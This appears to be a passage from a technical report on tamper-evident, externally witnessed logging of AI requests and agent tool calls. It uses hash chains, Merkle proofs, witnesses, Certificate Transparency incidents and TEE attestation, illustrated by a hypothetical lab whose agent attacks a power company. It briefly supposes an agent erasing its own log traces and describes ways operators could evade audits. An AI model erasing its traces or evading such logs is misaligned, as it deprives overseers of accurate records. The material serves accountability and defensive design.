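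The need for small size favors the opposite choice. An operating system such as Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, which nobody can check completely. Halo-record has about 5,300. *Separation of Duties* describes a control layer with only 1,635 lines and a policy file of 17 rules, yet it reports four faults in that layer, all found by running tests and none by reviewing the design. Small size makes checking possible, but someone has to test the code as well as read it. A small hypervisor-level recorder with no other duties probably comes closest to satisfying all three conditions, although it captures the least about why anything happened.

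### Finding out whether anything is missing

A hash chain can show that nobody edited the records in it, but it can still look valid when a record is missing. Help Net Security gives the example of an operator that deletes the records from an embarrassing day and recalculates the chain from that point. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, calls this problem integrity without completeness.

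Consecutive numbering is the simplest defence against deletion. Each record gets the next whole number, so deleting one from the middle of the log leaves a gap. Normal operation must never skip a number, or an operator can explain any gap as routine. Beshane's prototype enforces this by letting only one writer at a time assign a number and store the record. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests instead of skipping the number. When it restarts, it rejects any log whose numbers don't run unbroken from 0 to the last record. The VAP draft is looser, since it also suggests time-based identifiers (UUID version 7). These put records in order but aren't consecutive, so a missing record leaves no gap.

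Lab A can still delete a numbered record and renumber the rest, or cut off the newest records. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold the record count and latest hash from an earlier moment. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by selling this witness service. A witness can only protect records that exist, so the next methods concern events that never reached the log.

#### Recording the request first

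Lab A could log a request only after the model had finished with it, but a crash or a deliberate choice might then remove the awkward ones. Kamimura's refusal draft requires the operator to record each request before any safety check begins, and to record one outcome afterwards. The outcome must be a refusal, a successful generation or an error, and must carry the request's identifier. In symbols,

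|requests| = |refusals| + |generations| + |errors|

where the bars mean "the number of". Suppose that on 3 March Lab A logged one billion requests, 55 million refusals, 940 million generations and 4,999,999 errors. The outcomes add up to 999,999,999, so one request has no outcome, and an investigator can find it and ask why. The total alone is not enough, because a request with two outcomes would hide a request with none. The draft therefore also requires a one-to-one match between requests and outcomes.

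The operator has to explain an open request, and a specific request is much easier to investigate than a general suspicion that records are missing. An open request does not prove wrongdoing, because the model may still be working on it, a person may be reviewing it, or the machine may have crashed.

The rule covers requests to generate content, and Kamimura leaves agents' actions to other work. Lab A could extend the rule to those actions by treating each tool call as a separate request with one logged result. A similar rule for model replies would have exposed the replies that SWE-agent rejected without recording them, because the harness would have had to log each reply on arrival and the rejected ones would have had no logged outcome.

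Kamimura acknowledges that the rule can't catch every omission. If Lab A removes a request together with its outcome, the sum still balances, and only a commitment to the whole set of records would expose the deletion. If Lab A never logs the request, there is nothing to count. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a package of such records. The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

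#### Comparing with other counts

To find events that never reached the log, an investigator has to compare it with another record of the same activity that was kept for a different reason. Billing records are a good candidate because Lab A charges customers by the token. If the log shows 9.1 million output tokens for an account in March and the invoice lists 9.4 million, 300,000 tokens are missing from the log. Lab A also controls its billing system, but by April the customer has a copy of the invoice that Lab A cannot quietly change.

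Billing records cover only what somebody pays for. In the Lab A case, the commands might have come from an internal test system that Lab A never connected to the log, and nobody would have sent an invoice for that. Network counts are better for this case because Lab A's internet provider could report how much data left the building for the power company's address at 02:14, whether or not anyone paid for the request.

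Both comparisons produce innocent mismatches. A billing system may waive failed requests or give free credits, and a network counter includes software updates and repeated packets. Lab A and its auditors should agree in advance on how the counts relate and how large a difference needs an explanation. Otherwise Lab A could invent an excuse for every gap after seeing its size. A small loss would still go unnoticed, since the traffic from a short command can be smaller than the normal variation on a busy network.

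### Waiting for the record or risking its loss

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before putting it on the disk, and the data is lost if the power fails in between. Lab A must therefore either send the model's answer at once and risk losing the record in a crash, or hold the answer until the disk confirms the write. Beshane points out that neither cryptography nor background processing removes this choice.

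The prototype makes the choice visible by issuing a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt identifies the request, gives the record's number and shows whether the disk had confirmed the write. A customer who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. Beshane measured both options on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and 2,048-byte prompts.

| | Without waiting for the disk | Waiting for each record |
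|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 0.14 ms | 16 ms |
| Requests per second | About 27,200 | About 240 |

A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters when a model takes seconds to answer. The low throughput is a much bigger problem, since Lab A receives about 11,600 requests a second on average. Adding threads did not help, because records have to be numbered one at a time. With eight threads, throughput stayed near 243 requests a second and the median delay doubled to 32 milliseconds.

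Lab A could confirm many records with a single disk write, as databases commonly do, or run many separately numbered logs at once. If it runs separate logs, it has to commit to a list of them, or a whole log could disappear without leaving a gap in the numbering of the others.

These figures come from one author's tests on one computer, with a simple rule-based filter instead of a model. Beshane built this version after the released prototype did not match the performance claimed in an earlier paper, and this time published the overhead of each option separately. The comparison between the two options is more useful than the exact speeds.

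Records can also be lost when several programs write to the log at once. *Separation of Duties* reports a complete log when the tests ran one after another, but with simultaneous writers, records vanished without any error message. The loss was 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them silently. A lock that admitted one writer at a time, together with a forced write to disk, eliminated the loss in every test but made each write about 4.5 times slower. A log that works in a demonstration may therefore lose records under heavy use, and an investigator could mistake the gaps for a cover-up.

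Waiting is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo. Lab A could answer ordinary chat without waiting, but require a confirmed record before any tool sends a command to an outside machine. If the system then crashed at 02:14, the log would contain a command with no result. The investigator would not know whether the command went out, but would know what to look for in the power company's records. If Lab A instead sent the command before recording it, a crash could leave Lab A with no trace of a command that the power company had received.

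Lab A also has to decide what the service should do if the log stops working. Beshane's prototype refuses further requests, which keeps the log complete but lets an attacker shut down the service, for example by filling the disk. If the service kept running without a log, the same attacker could act unrecorded. For a tool that can reach a power grid, stopping seems clearly the better choice.

### What the law requires

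The EU AI Act requires much less than the record above. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system's automatic logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

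The article does not require hashes, signatures, consecutive numbers or any other protection against alteration, although Kamimura's VAP draft lists tamper-evident storage among its requirements. A regulator might argue that a log anyone can rewrite does not give the "level of traceability" the article requires, but a company could contest that interpretation.

Article 19 requires providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, which use a system in their work. If the power company took seven months to trace the attack, Lab A could lawfully have deleted the logs by then. Kamimura's refusal draft suggests keeping logs for at least two years for regulated services and five for those that need the most assurance.

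None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include all three articles. Even after those dates, the duties might not cover Lab A's service, because they apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. A general coding agent does not become a high-risk system just because someone uses it to attack a power company.

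Standards may eventually specify the details. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC have two drafts on logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which sets out common requirements and a data model for AI logs, and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and the standards catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*.

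Some existing standards cover the protection of logs. *Separation of Duties* notes that NIST SP 800-53, the US government's security catalogue, includes a control against unauthorised modification and deletion of audit records. An organisation can meet that control with passwords and access rights, which stop an intruder or a junior engineer from altering the records but don't stop the organisation itself. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging, and that insurers have begun to ask about it. He has a commercial interest in that demand, and says most of halo-record's users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

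Customers often want their data kept only briefly or not at all. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers zero-retention terms, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. Lab A could honour such terms and still log the time, the account pseudonym and a salted hash of the text. It could send the salt back with the answer, so a customer who kept both could later prove what the model had output.

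That would work for an honest customer with a complaint, but an attacker would throw away the text and the salt. The investigator could then prove that a request took place at 02:14 but would have no way to read it. Lab A could reduce this risk by excluding tools that reach outside machines from its zero-retention terms, or by keeping a record of the tool calls even where it deletes the conversation.

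## Building an append-only log that outsiders can check

Once Lab A has decided what to record, it needs to arrange the records so that an outsider can tell if anyone changes them later. The simplest arrangement is a hash chain. It starts from a fixed value h<sub>0</sub>, usually a row of zeros, and adds one link for each record:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> || record<sub>n</sub>)

Because the formula contains no secret, an engineer who edits the third of eight records can calculate new values for h<sub>3</sub> to h<sub>8</sub>, overwrite the old ones and leave a chain that still passes verification. An ordinary server could probably recalculate the values for a day of Lab A's records in under an hour.

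If an outsider has kept the old h<sub>8</sub>, the engineer must instead find a different series of records that ends in the same hash. Kao shows that the chance of finding two such series, each with at most n records, is at most n times the chance of finding a collision in the hash function. For SHA-256, that chance is negligible even when n is one billion.

Kao's proof works for two series of the same length but has a gap when the lengths differ. An attacker could then also succeed by finding an input that hashes to the all-zero starting value, which collision resistance alone doesn't rule out. Signing the number of records together with the final hash closes the gap.

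### Protecting old entries from an intruder

An intruder who takes over the logging machine at 03:00 can use any key stored there. If Lab A protects every record with the same key, the intruder can alter the 02:14 record and seal it again. Forward security prevents this by changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property for logs in 1997 and called it forward integrity.

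Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give a full design. The logging machine begins with a secret key A<sub>0</sub>, which it shares with a trusted machine somewhere else. For record number j, it takes these steps:

1. It derives an encryption key from A<sub>j</sub> and the type of record, and encrypts the record.
2. It adds the encrypted record to a hash chain.
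3. It uses A<sub>j</sub> to calculate a message authentication code for the new end of the chain. This is a short tag that only someone with the key can produce or check.
4. It hashes A<sub>j</sub> to get the next key, A<sub>j+1</sub>, and erases A<sub>j</sub> and the encryption key.

Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who finds A<sub>500</sub> can calculate A<sub>501</sub> but not A<sub>499</sub>. The intruder therefore can't read records 0 to 499 or forge replacements for them. The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub> and can recalculate every key.

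The intruder can write anything from record 500 onwards. They can also delete older records, but they can't forge replacements. Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect, because a log that stops at record 490 looks as if the machine crashed. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing record and destroy the last key when it shuts down normally. An intruder who arrives later can't produce a closing record for an earlier point, so a log without one is suspect.

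Anyone who holds A<sub>0</sub> can forge the whole log, so only a trusted party can be allowed to check it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separated creating a log from verifying it, so outsiders can check a forward-secure log without being able to write one.

Forward security does little to restrain the operator. Lab A could keep a copy of A<sub>0</sub> instead of erasing it, and nobody outside would know. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no method can protect records written after an attacker gains control of the machine, and Lab A has had control since the first record. The technique is still worth using against outside intruders and against agents that break into the logging system.

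### A tree of eight records

Hash chains are also slow to check. The 02:14 request was number 93,140,254 of one billion that day. To show that it belongs to a chain whose final value an investigator already holds, Lab A would have to supply the 907 million links after it. Even if the chain contained only hashes of records, those links would total about 29 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree needs far less. Lab A hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For eight records the tree looks like this:

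```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Most current logs compute h3 = H(0 || record 3) and h34 = H(1 || h3 || h4). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. Lab A signs the root together with the number of records and the time, and the signed result is the tree head.

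An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. Suppose record 3 is the 02:14 command. Lab A sends the investigator the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The investigator then makes four calculations:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 and h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 and h5678 to get the root.

If this root matches the one in a tree head the investigator already had, record 3 was in the log when Lab A signed that head, and nobody has changed it since. The investigator learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records, as long as Lab A salted them.

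A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose that an outsider has a tree head from when the log had six records. Its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Lab A now presents a tree head for eight records and sends three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider checks them in two steps:

1. Combine h1234 and h56. The result must equal the old root.
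2. Combine h56 and h78 to get h5678, then combine h1234 with that. The result must equal the new root.

The same h1234 and h56 appear in both calculations, so the first six records must be the same in both trees. If Lab A had edited record 3 in the meantime, no single value of h1234 would produce both roots. The outsider can check this without seeing any records, and afterwards needs to keep only the newer tree head.

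### From eight records to a year of traffic

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of one billion records, a proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. In a log of a year of Lab A's traffic, which is 365 billion records, it contains 39 hashes, or 1,248 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, showed how to use Merkle trees in a log whose operator nobody trusts. Earlier systems had mostly assumed an honest author. In their system, auditors repeatedly demand the two kinds of proof described above. They tested it on a log of 80 million events, made by replaying four million real events from their department's servers twenty times. An inclusion proof for a random event averaged about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs were larger than the minimum partly because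 they stored searchable labels beside every hash.

They measured these speeds on a desktop processor of the time:

| Task | Number per second |
|---|---|
| Adding events and signing a tree head for each | 1,750 |
| The same, with another processor making the signatures | 10,500 |
| Adding events and signing one tree head in every 16 (an estimate) | 17,000 |
| Adding events while other processors calculate and sign the tree heads | 38,000 |
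| Producing inclusion proofs for recent events held in memory | 8,600 |
| Producing inclusion proofs for random events anywhere on the disk | 32 |

Lab A averages 11,600 requests a second, and even this old machine could have kept up with that if it had signed tree heads in batches. Signing every one took 83% of its processing time. The rate for old events was slow because the disk had to find scattered pieces of the tree. That would rarely matter to an investigator, who might need proofs for a few hundred records.

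The design also lets an operator delete old records while keeping the log tamper-evident. Each record has a label, such as "keep", and each point in the tree combines the labels beneath it. The hashes also cover these labels. When Lab A deletes a branch, it keeps the hash and label at the top, which prove that nothing underneath had the "keep" label. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted all events except those from a single server, which left 1.92% of the events in 2.29% of the original space. Lab A could use this to honour limits on how long it keeps customers' data. However, the labels have to be right from the start, and auditors must finish any checks that depend on a branch before Lab A deletes it.

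A tree reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a tree head can freely alter the records it covers. They also assume at least one honest auditor.

### Two histories for two audiences

A log operator can show different versions of the log to different audiences, which is called a split view, equivocation or a fork. Suppose Lab A keeps two trees for 3 March. One contains the 02:14 command, and Lab A shows its tree heads to the regulator, which already knows about the command from another source. The other omits the command, and Lab A shows its tree heads to the power company. Every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds for both audiences because each tree is valid on its own.

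The two audiences can detect a split view by comparing their tree heads. If the heads have the same record count but different roots, Lab A's signatures on them prove that it kept two histories. If the counts differ, the audiences can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which Lab A cannot produce.

In a gossip protocol, a log's users share the tree heads they receive with one another or with auditors. Crosby and Wallach want users to do this immediately after adding a record, so that a user who later sides with the operator can't help erase that record. Gossip needs many participants who talk to each other, but the power company might never have contact with Lab A's other customers.

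Witnesses are more dependable. A witness stores the latest tree head it has approved. When Lab A sends a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old head and countersigns the new head only if the proof is valid. Outsiders then refuse any tree head without enough countersignatures. Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early, related scheme in which logging machines regularly write the ends of one another's hash chains into their own logs.

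Suppose a tree head needs countersignatures from k of n witnesses. Two conflicting heads need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one corrupt witness could be enough for a split view. With a threshold of four, Lab A would have to corrupt three witnesses, but it could not issue valid tree heads if two went offline.

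Lab A can still rewrite whatever it has recorded since the last countersigned head. With one head a minute, that is about 694,000 records. A minute is probably too short for a company to learn of a complaint and stage a cover-up, but it is more than enough for an agent to remove its own traces. Actions such as commands to outside machines may therefore have to wait for a countersigned head.

### Choosing the witnesses

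Lab A could ask several kinds of organisation to act as witnesses.

| Candidate | Independence | Delay | What it learns about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | It can punish Lab A, but a rival government would not trust it | Seconds, if it runs an automatic service day and night | The exact record count, usually under a duty of confidentiality |
| Government AI safety institute | Its staff understand the technology, but it may depend on Lab A for voluntary access to models | Seconds, with the same need for a reliable service | The exact record count |
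| Rival lab | It has a strong motive to report a forgery, and also a motive to obstruct Lab A or to trade favours with it | Seconds | The exact record count, which shows a competitor how demand changes from minute to minute |
| Time-stamping service, a company that signs a hash together with the time | It has little stake in the result, but Lab A pays it and its government could compel it | Seconds | Nothing, if it receives only a hash at regular intervals |
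| Public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain | No single company or government controls a large one | Seconds to about an hour, depending on the network | Nothing, if Lab A posts only a hash at regular intervals |

Time-stamping services and blockchains receive less information because they only record the date of a hash. They don't check that each new version of the log extends the previous one, so someone else has to collect the hashes and demand consistency proofs.

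Lab A could hide its traffic volume from proper witnesses by using two levels of trees. It would build a tree for each minute's records and put a salted commitment to that tree's head into an outer log. The outer log would grow by 1,440 entries a day whether Lab A was busy or idle, and witnesses would check only that log. An investigator would need one proof for the minute's tree and another for the outer log. With average traffic in that minute and a year of minutes in the outer log, each proof would contain 20 hashes. Together they would take 1,280 bytes, only 32 more than a proof from a single tree.

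No candidate in the table is convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses. A regulator, a rival lab and a foreign institute would be unlikely to all collude with Lab A. If a rival government suspects a state attack, at least one witness would have to be an organisation that this government trusts.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compared blockchains with four alternatives: no outside record, signed digests, transparency logs and time-stamping services. They argue that only a blockchain lets two parties in a dispute verify a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. Their own protocol weakens this claim, because the checker has to learn which blockchain account belongs to the operator. If nobody settled this in advance, Lab A could post two histories from two accounts and later reveal the more convenient one.

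Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a design proposal prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, makes more modest claims about blockchains. A hash on a blockchain proves that a record existed by the time the network accepted it but, like any hash, doesn't show that the record was accurate. The order of entries may also reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events, so Lab A would still have to number its own records.

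### What happened to the web's certificate logs

Certificate Transparency has tested public logs on a very large scale. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file stating that a public key belongs to the site. Browsers accept certificates from many organisations, called certification authorities, and nearly any of them can issue one for any site. A careless or hacked authority can therefore help an attacker impersonate the bank.

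Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the remedy as public logs in which anyone can notice a suspect certificate and also audit the logs themselves. They wanted browsers eventually to reject certificates that no log contained, and the main browsers now require evidence of logging. (The logs in use mostly follow the first version of the standard, which has the same kind of Merkle tree.)

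A log returns a signed timestamp for each new certificate as a promise to add it soon. According to the draft of the new standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen such a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to supply one is evidence that the log isn't working correctly.

#### Certificates that nobody had asked for

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said employees had created it during testing, and reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec searched again and reported another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After further problems, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

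Outsiders could show that the company under suspicion had given an incomplete account, using a record that the company couldn't withdraw. An investigator of Lab A would hope for something close to this.

In a later case, public logs held evidence of unapproved certificates for over a year before anybody acted on it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates, without Cloudflare's approval, for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the network company uses for a public service. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out, and admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them.

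#### A single wrong bit

In mid-2021, one bit flipped in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault. This corrupted the stored hash of a single certificate, and the log then signed tree heads that included the corrupted hash. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, discovered the error when his software downloaded the certificates, rebuilt the tree and got a different root from the signed one.

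DigiCert could not repair its Yeti 2022 log because nobody could find a certificate that matched the damaged hash, and correcting the hash would have contradicted tree heads that DigiCert had already signed. It had to retire the log and start a replacement. The damage was limited because the log covered only certificates expiring in 2022, and because certificates normally carry timestamps from more than one log.

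The checks worked, but they could not distinguish an accident from fraud. Lab A should expect such accidents when it writes a billion records a day. It could have a second machine rebuild each tree from the stored records before anyone signs the root, and it could start a new log every day so that a fault spoils only one day's log. It should also agree with its witnesses in advance on how to document an innocent failure.

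#### A stolen key

In May 2020, attackers used flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers, to break into the machines running another DigiCert log, CT2. DigiCert announced that the attackers could have obtained the log's signing key, though it thought they hadn't realised this and had used the machines for other purposes.

No inclusion or consistency proof failed. DigiCert discovered the break-in by examining its servers. Checking signatures would not have revealed it, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. A thief could have signed timestamps for certificates that were never added to the log, or created a second version of the log's history. DigiCert advised others not to trust anything the log had signed after the break-in and withdrew the log from use.

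Countersigned tree heads would help Lab A if its signing key were stolen. The thief could not change any history that the witnesses had already approved, or get them to approve a conflicting one. Lab A could also keep the key in a separate hardware device that signs with it but never releases it.

#### How far the comparison goes

Split views remain a weak point even on the web. Browsers never adopted gossip widely, partly because the timestamps a browser collects reveal which sites its user visited. Newer logs for software releases, such as Sigsum, require countersignatures from witnesses instead.

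A more basic difference between Lab A's log and a certificate log is that the public can't read Lab A's. Ayer found the Yeti fault by downloading every entry, and a witness that receives only tree heads could not have found it. Lab A could give an auditor the salted hash of every record, about 32 gigabytes a day. The auditor could then rebuild the tree without reading any prompts, but couldn't recognise a suspicious record the way Google recognised a certificate for its own domain.

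Browsers also push certification authorities to log their certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. Lab A faces no equivalent pressure unless somebody creates it. For example, a tool that controls power equipment could reject any command sent without proof that a witnessed log contains it.

### Prototypes for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 records and posts a hash covering each batch to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial records in ten places and checked which protections revealed the changes.

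| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With hashes on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last record, which has no later link to expose them. The bottom row, where the operator rewrites its log and recalculates every hash, matters most for Lab A. This in effect creates a second history, and only the outside record revealed it. The high rates in the other rows are for a tamperer who doesn't recalculate the hashes. If the tamperer had done so, the hash chain alone would have caught nothing.

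The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for plain logging in the same test. Roughly one record in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the program had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. Each record needed 512 bytes, up from 272 for plain logging. Posting the hashes for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum. This estimate combines the work measured on a test network with assumed prices.

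Nearly all of these tests used artificial data, but the researchers also replayed five real SWE-agent runs, with 38 events in total, and found a similar pattern of delays. They acknowledge that an operator could delay posting a hash to get more time to rewrite records, and that somebody has to watch for late hashes. The blockchain doesn't store the records themselves, so if the operator loses them, investigators can prove that a log existed but can't read it.

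*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs the actions of agents on a person's own computer. PunkGo took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, including saving the record and updating the tree, and handled about 400 actions a second. That is enough for one person's agents but far below Lab A's 11,600 requests a second. With 10,000 records, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, matching the theoretical size.

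Producing that proof took 19 milliseconds because the program loads every hash in the tree, although it needs only 14. It does the same for each new record, so the total work grows with the square of the log's length, and a planned test with 100,000 records proved impractical. This is a flaw in the prototype rather than in Merkle trees. Crosby and Wallach had avoided it seventeen years earlier by storing the finished parts of the tree where their program could find them directly.

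PunkGo's threat model is a more serious obstacle for incident investigations. PunkGo protects the log from the agents, and in one test it detected a change made directly in the database. But Zhang says it doesn't defend against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the records and rebuild the tree. At Lab A, the person with that control works for the operator. PunkGo can export signed tree heads in a format that witnesses could use, but it doesn't yet send them to anyone.

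Both prototypes use well-understood cryptography, and their speeds suggest that this cryptography would hardly slow an agent down. Neither prototype has been shown to work with independent witnesses during a real dispute.

### A common format for receipts

A standard format would help witnesses and investigators who deal with several AI companies. The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group has been designing one, mainly for software suppliers. By October 2025 it had sent its main architecture document to the IETF's steering group for approval.

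In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, such as "this program passed these tests", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its published rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature, so anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service. Lab A could register a tree head every minute this way, or register individual records, as in Kamimura's proposal for refusals.

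A receipt shows that somebody registered a statement, but the statement may be false. SCITT requires a service to show everyone the same history but doesn't specify how outsiders should check that it does. If Lab A ran its own transparency service, the receipts would add little to the lab's own signature. Someone else would have to run the service, or independent witnesses would have to countersign its tree heads.

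## Proving which code a machine ran

A tamper-evident log can preserve false records as well as true ones, so an investigator also needs to know which program wrote them. Lab A's engineers can normally change that program at any time. Attestation reveals such a change because the processor signs a report identifying the code it loaded.

Most TEEs in data centres are now confidential virtual machines, which are complete virtual computers that the processor isolates from the rest of the server. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. An older Intel design, SGX, isolates a single program. In all three, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so neither the hypervisor nor an administrator should be able to read it.

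### From start-up to a signed report

Suppose Lab A runs its logging program, the recorder, in a confidential virtual machine. The details differ between manufacturers, but a check generally goes like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the recorder.
2. The machine combines each hash with the earlier ones to form a measurement. Software can add to the measurement but can't reset it.
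3. The investigator sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the challenge and the version of its own firmware into a report, and signs it with a key that belongs to that one chip.
5. The investigator checks the signature, then the certificates that connect the chip's key to the manufacturer. The challenge proves that the report is new, and the firmware version shows whether the machine has any known flaws.
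6. The investigator compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should produce.

The measurement works like a hash chain:

M<sub>n</sub> = H(M<sub>n−1</sub> || H(component<sub>n</sub>))

If the components are an operating system, a settings file and the recorder, in that order, then changing one line of the settings file changes both M<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>3</sub>. Lab A can't hide the change by adjusting the recorder unless it can break the hash function.

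But the measurement covers only what its designers included. Gloria Z, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the AI safety institute MIRI, considers omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. If Lab A's recorder read the setting "log tool calls: yes" from a file outside the measurement, an engineer could change "yes" to "no" and the report would still match.

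Software can also change after the machine has measured it. Someone who takes over the operating system could swap a file or alter a setting without changing the original measurement. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk by including its configuration file in the measurement. A small program then runs before anything else and enforces what the file requires.

### Connecting the hash to source code

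An investigator can conclude from a matching measurement that the machine loaded a program with a certain hash. To find out what the program does, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the program was built from it.

Proving which code a machine ran is hard because building the same source code twice often gives two slightly different programs. The build tools may insert the date, process files in a different order or fetch a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing every input, including the compiler and the libraries, by its hash. Anyone with the source code can then repeat the build and should get a bit-for-bit identical program.

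Reproducible builds are still uncommon. Developers often have a trusted outside service, such as GitHub Actions, build the program and sign a statement about what went into it instead. The investigator then has to trust GitHub rather than repeat the build. Lab A might also refuse to publish the code that runs its models. It could let an auditor read the code in private, rebuild the program and publish only the hash, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

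The list of approved programs also needs protection. Otherwise, Lab A could approve a special version of the recorder that skips one customer's tool calls, run it for a night, and then delete every trace of it. If the approved hashes are in a public append-only log, and customers' software rejects any program that isn't listed, Lab A can't run the special version for those customers without leaving a permanent entry. An investigator can then see in April which versions Lab A had approved by 3 March and demand the source code for each, although the log won't stop Lab A from approving a bad program.

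### Keeping the signing key away from staff

An ordinary logging key sits in a file or a key store that some of Lab A's staff can use. A recorder in a TEE can create its own key instead. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024), a design for a commercial network of AI servers, describes the usual pattern. The program generates a key pair inside the TEE and then ties the public key to the attestation report.

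AMD's and Intel's reports each have 64 bytes that the program can fill with any data. Lab A's recorder could use 32 of them for a hash of its public key and the other 32 for the investigator's challenge. The signed report then shows that a program with this measurement, running on a genuine chip, presented this public key. The investigator still has to read the source code to confirm that the program never reveals the private key.

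If it doesn't, Lab A's staff can't sign a false record in the recorder's name. They also can't replace the recorder with a modified one, because the modified one would have a different measurement. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain verified in all 28 runs even though the researchers had changed the agent's harness. Attestation would have exposed the false records, because the changed harness would not have matched the published hash.

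For this to work, Lab A would have to put enough of its system inside the TEE. If the harness and the tool executor stay outside, they can send the recorder a false entry saying that the agent read a status page when it actually opened a circuit breaker, and the recorder will sign it. The recorder should therefore receive the exact command that goes out to the network, preferably by being the only program that can send it.

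Restarts are another weak point. Lab A controls the disk, so it could shut the recorder down at 02:20 and restart it with the saved files from 02:10. From those files alone, the recorder could not detect that ten minutes of records were missing. To prevent this, the recorder can fetch the latest tree head from a witness each time it starts, and stop if its own log is older.

### Accelerators and the edge of the protected area

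Large models run mostly on accelerators, chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs that do the arithmetic. If the TEE covered only the CPU, Lab A could read or alter the model's data as soon as it reached the GPU.

NVIDIA has added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key that the company fuses into the chip at the factory and never exposes to software. An NVIDIA service checks the GPU's and processor's reports together against known good values. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after this check succeeds. These steps normally happen once, when the machine starts, so they don't delay individual requests.

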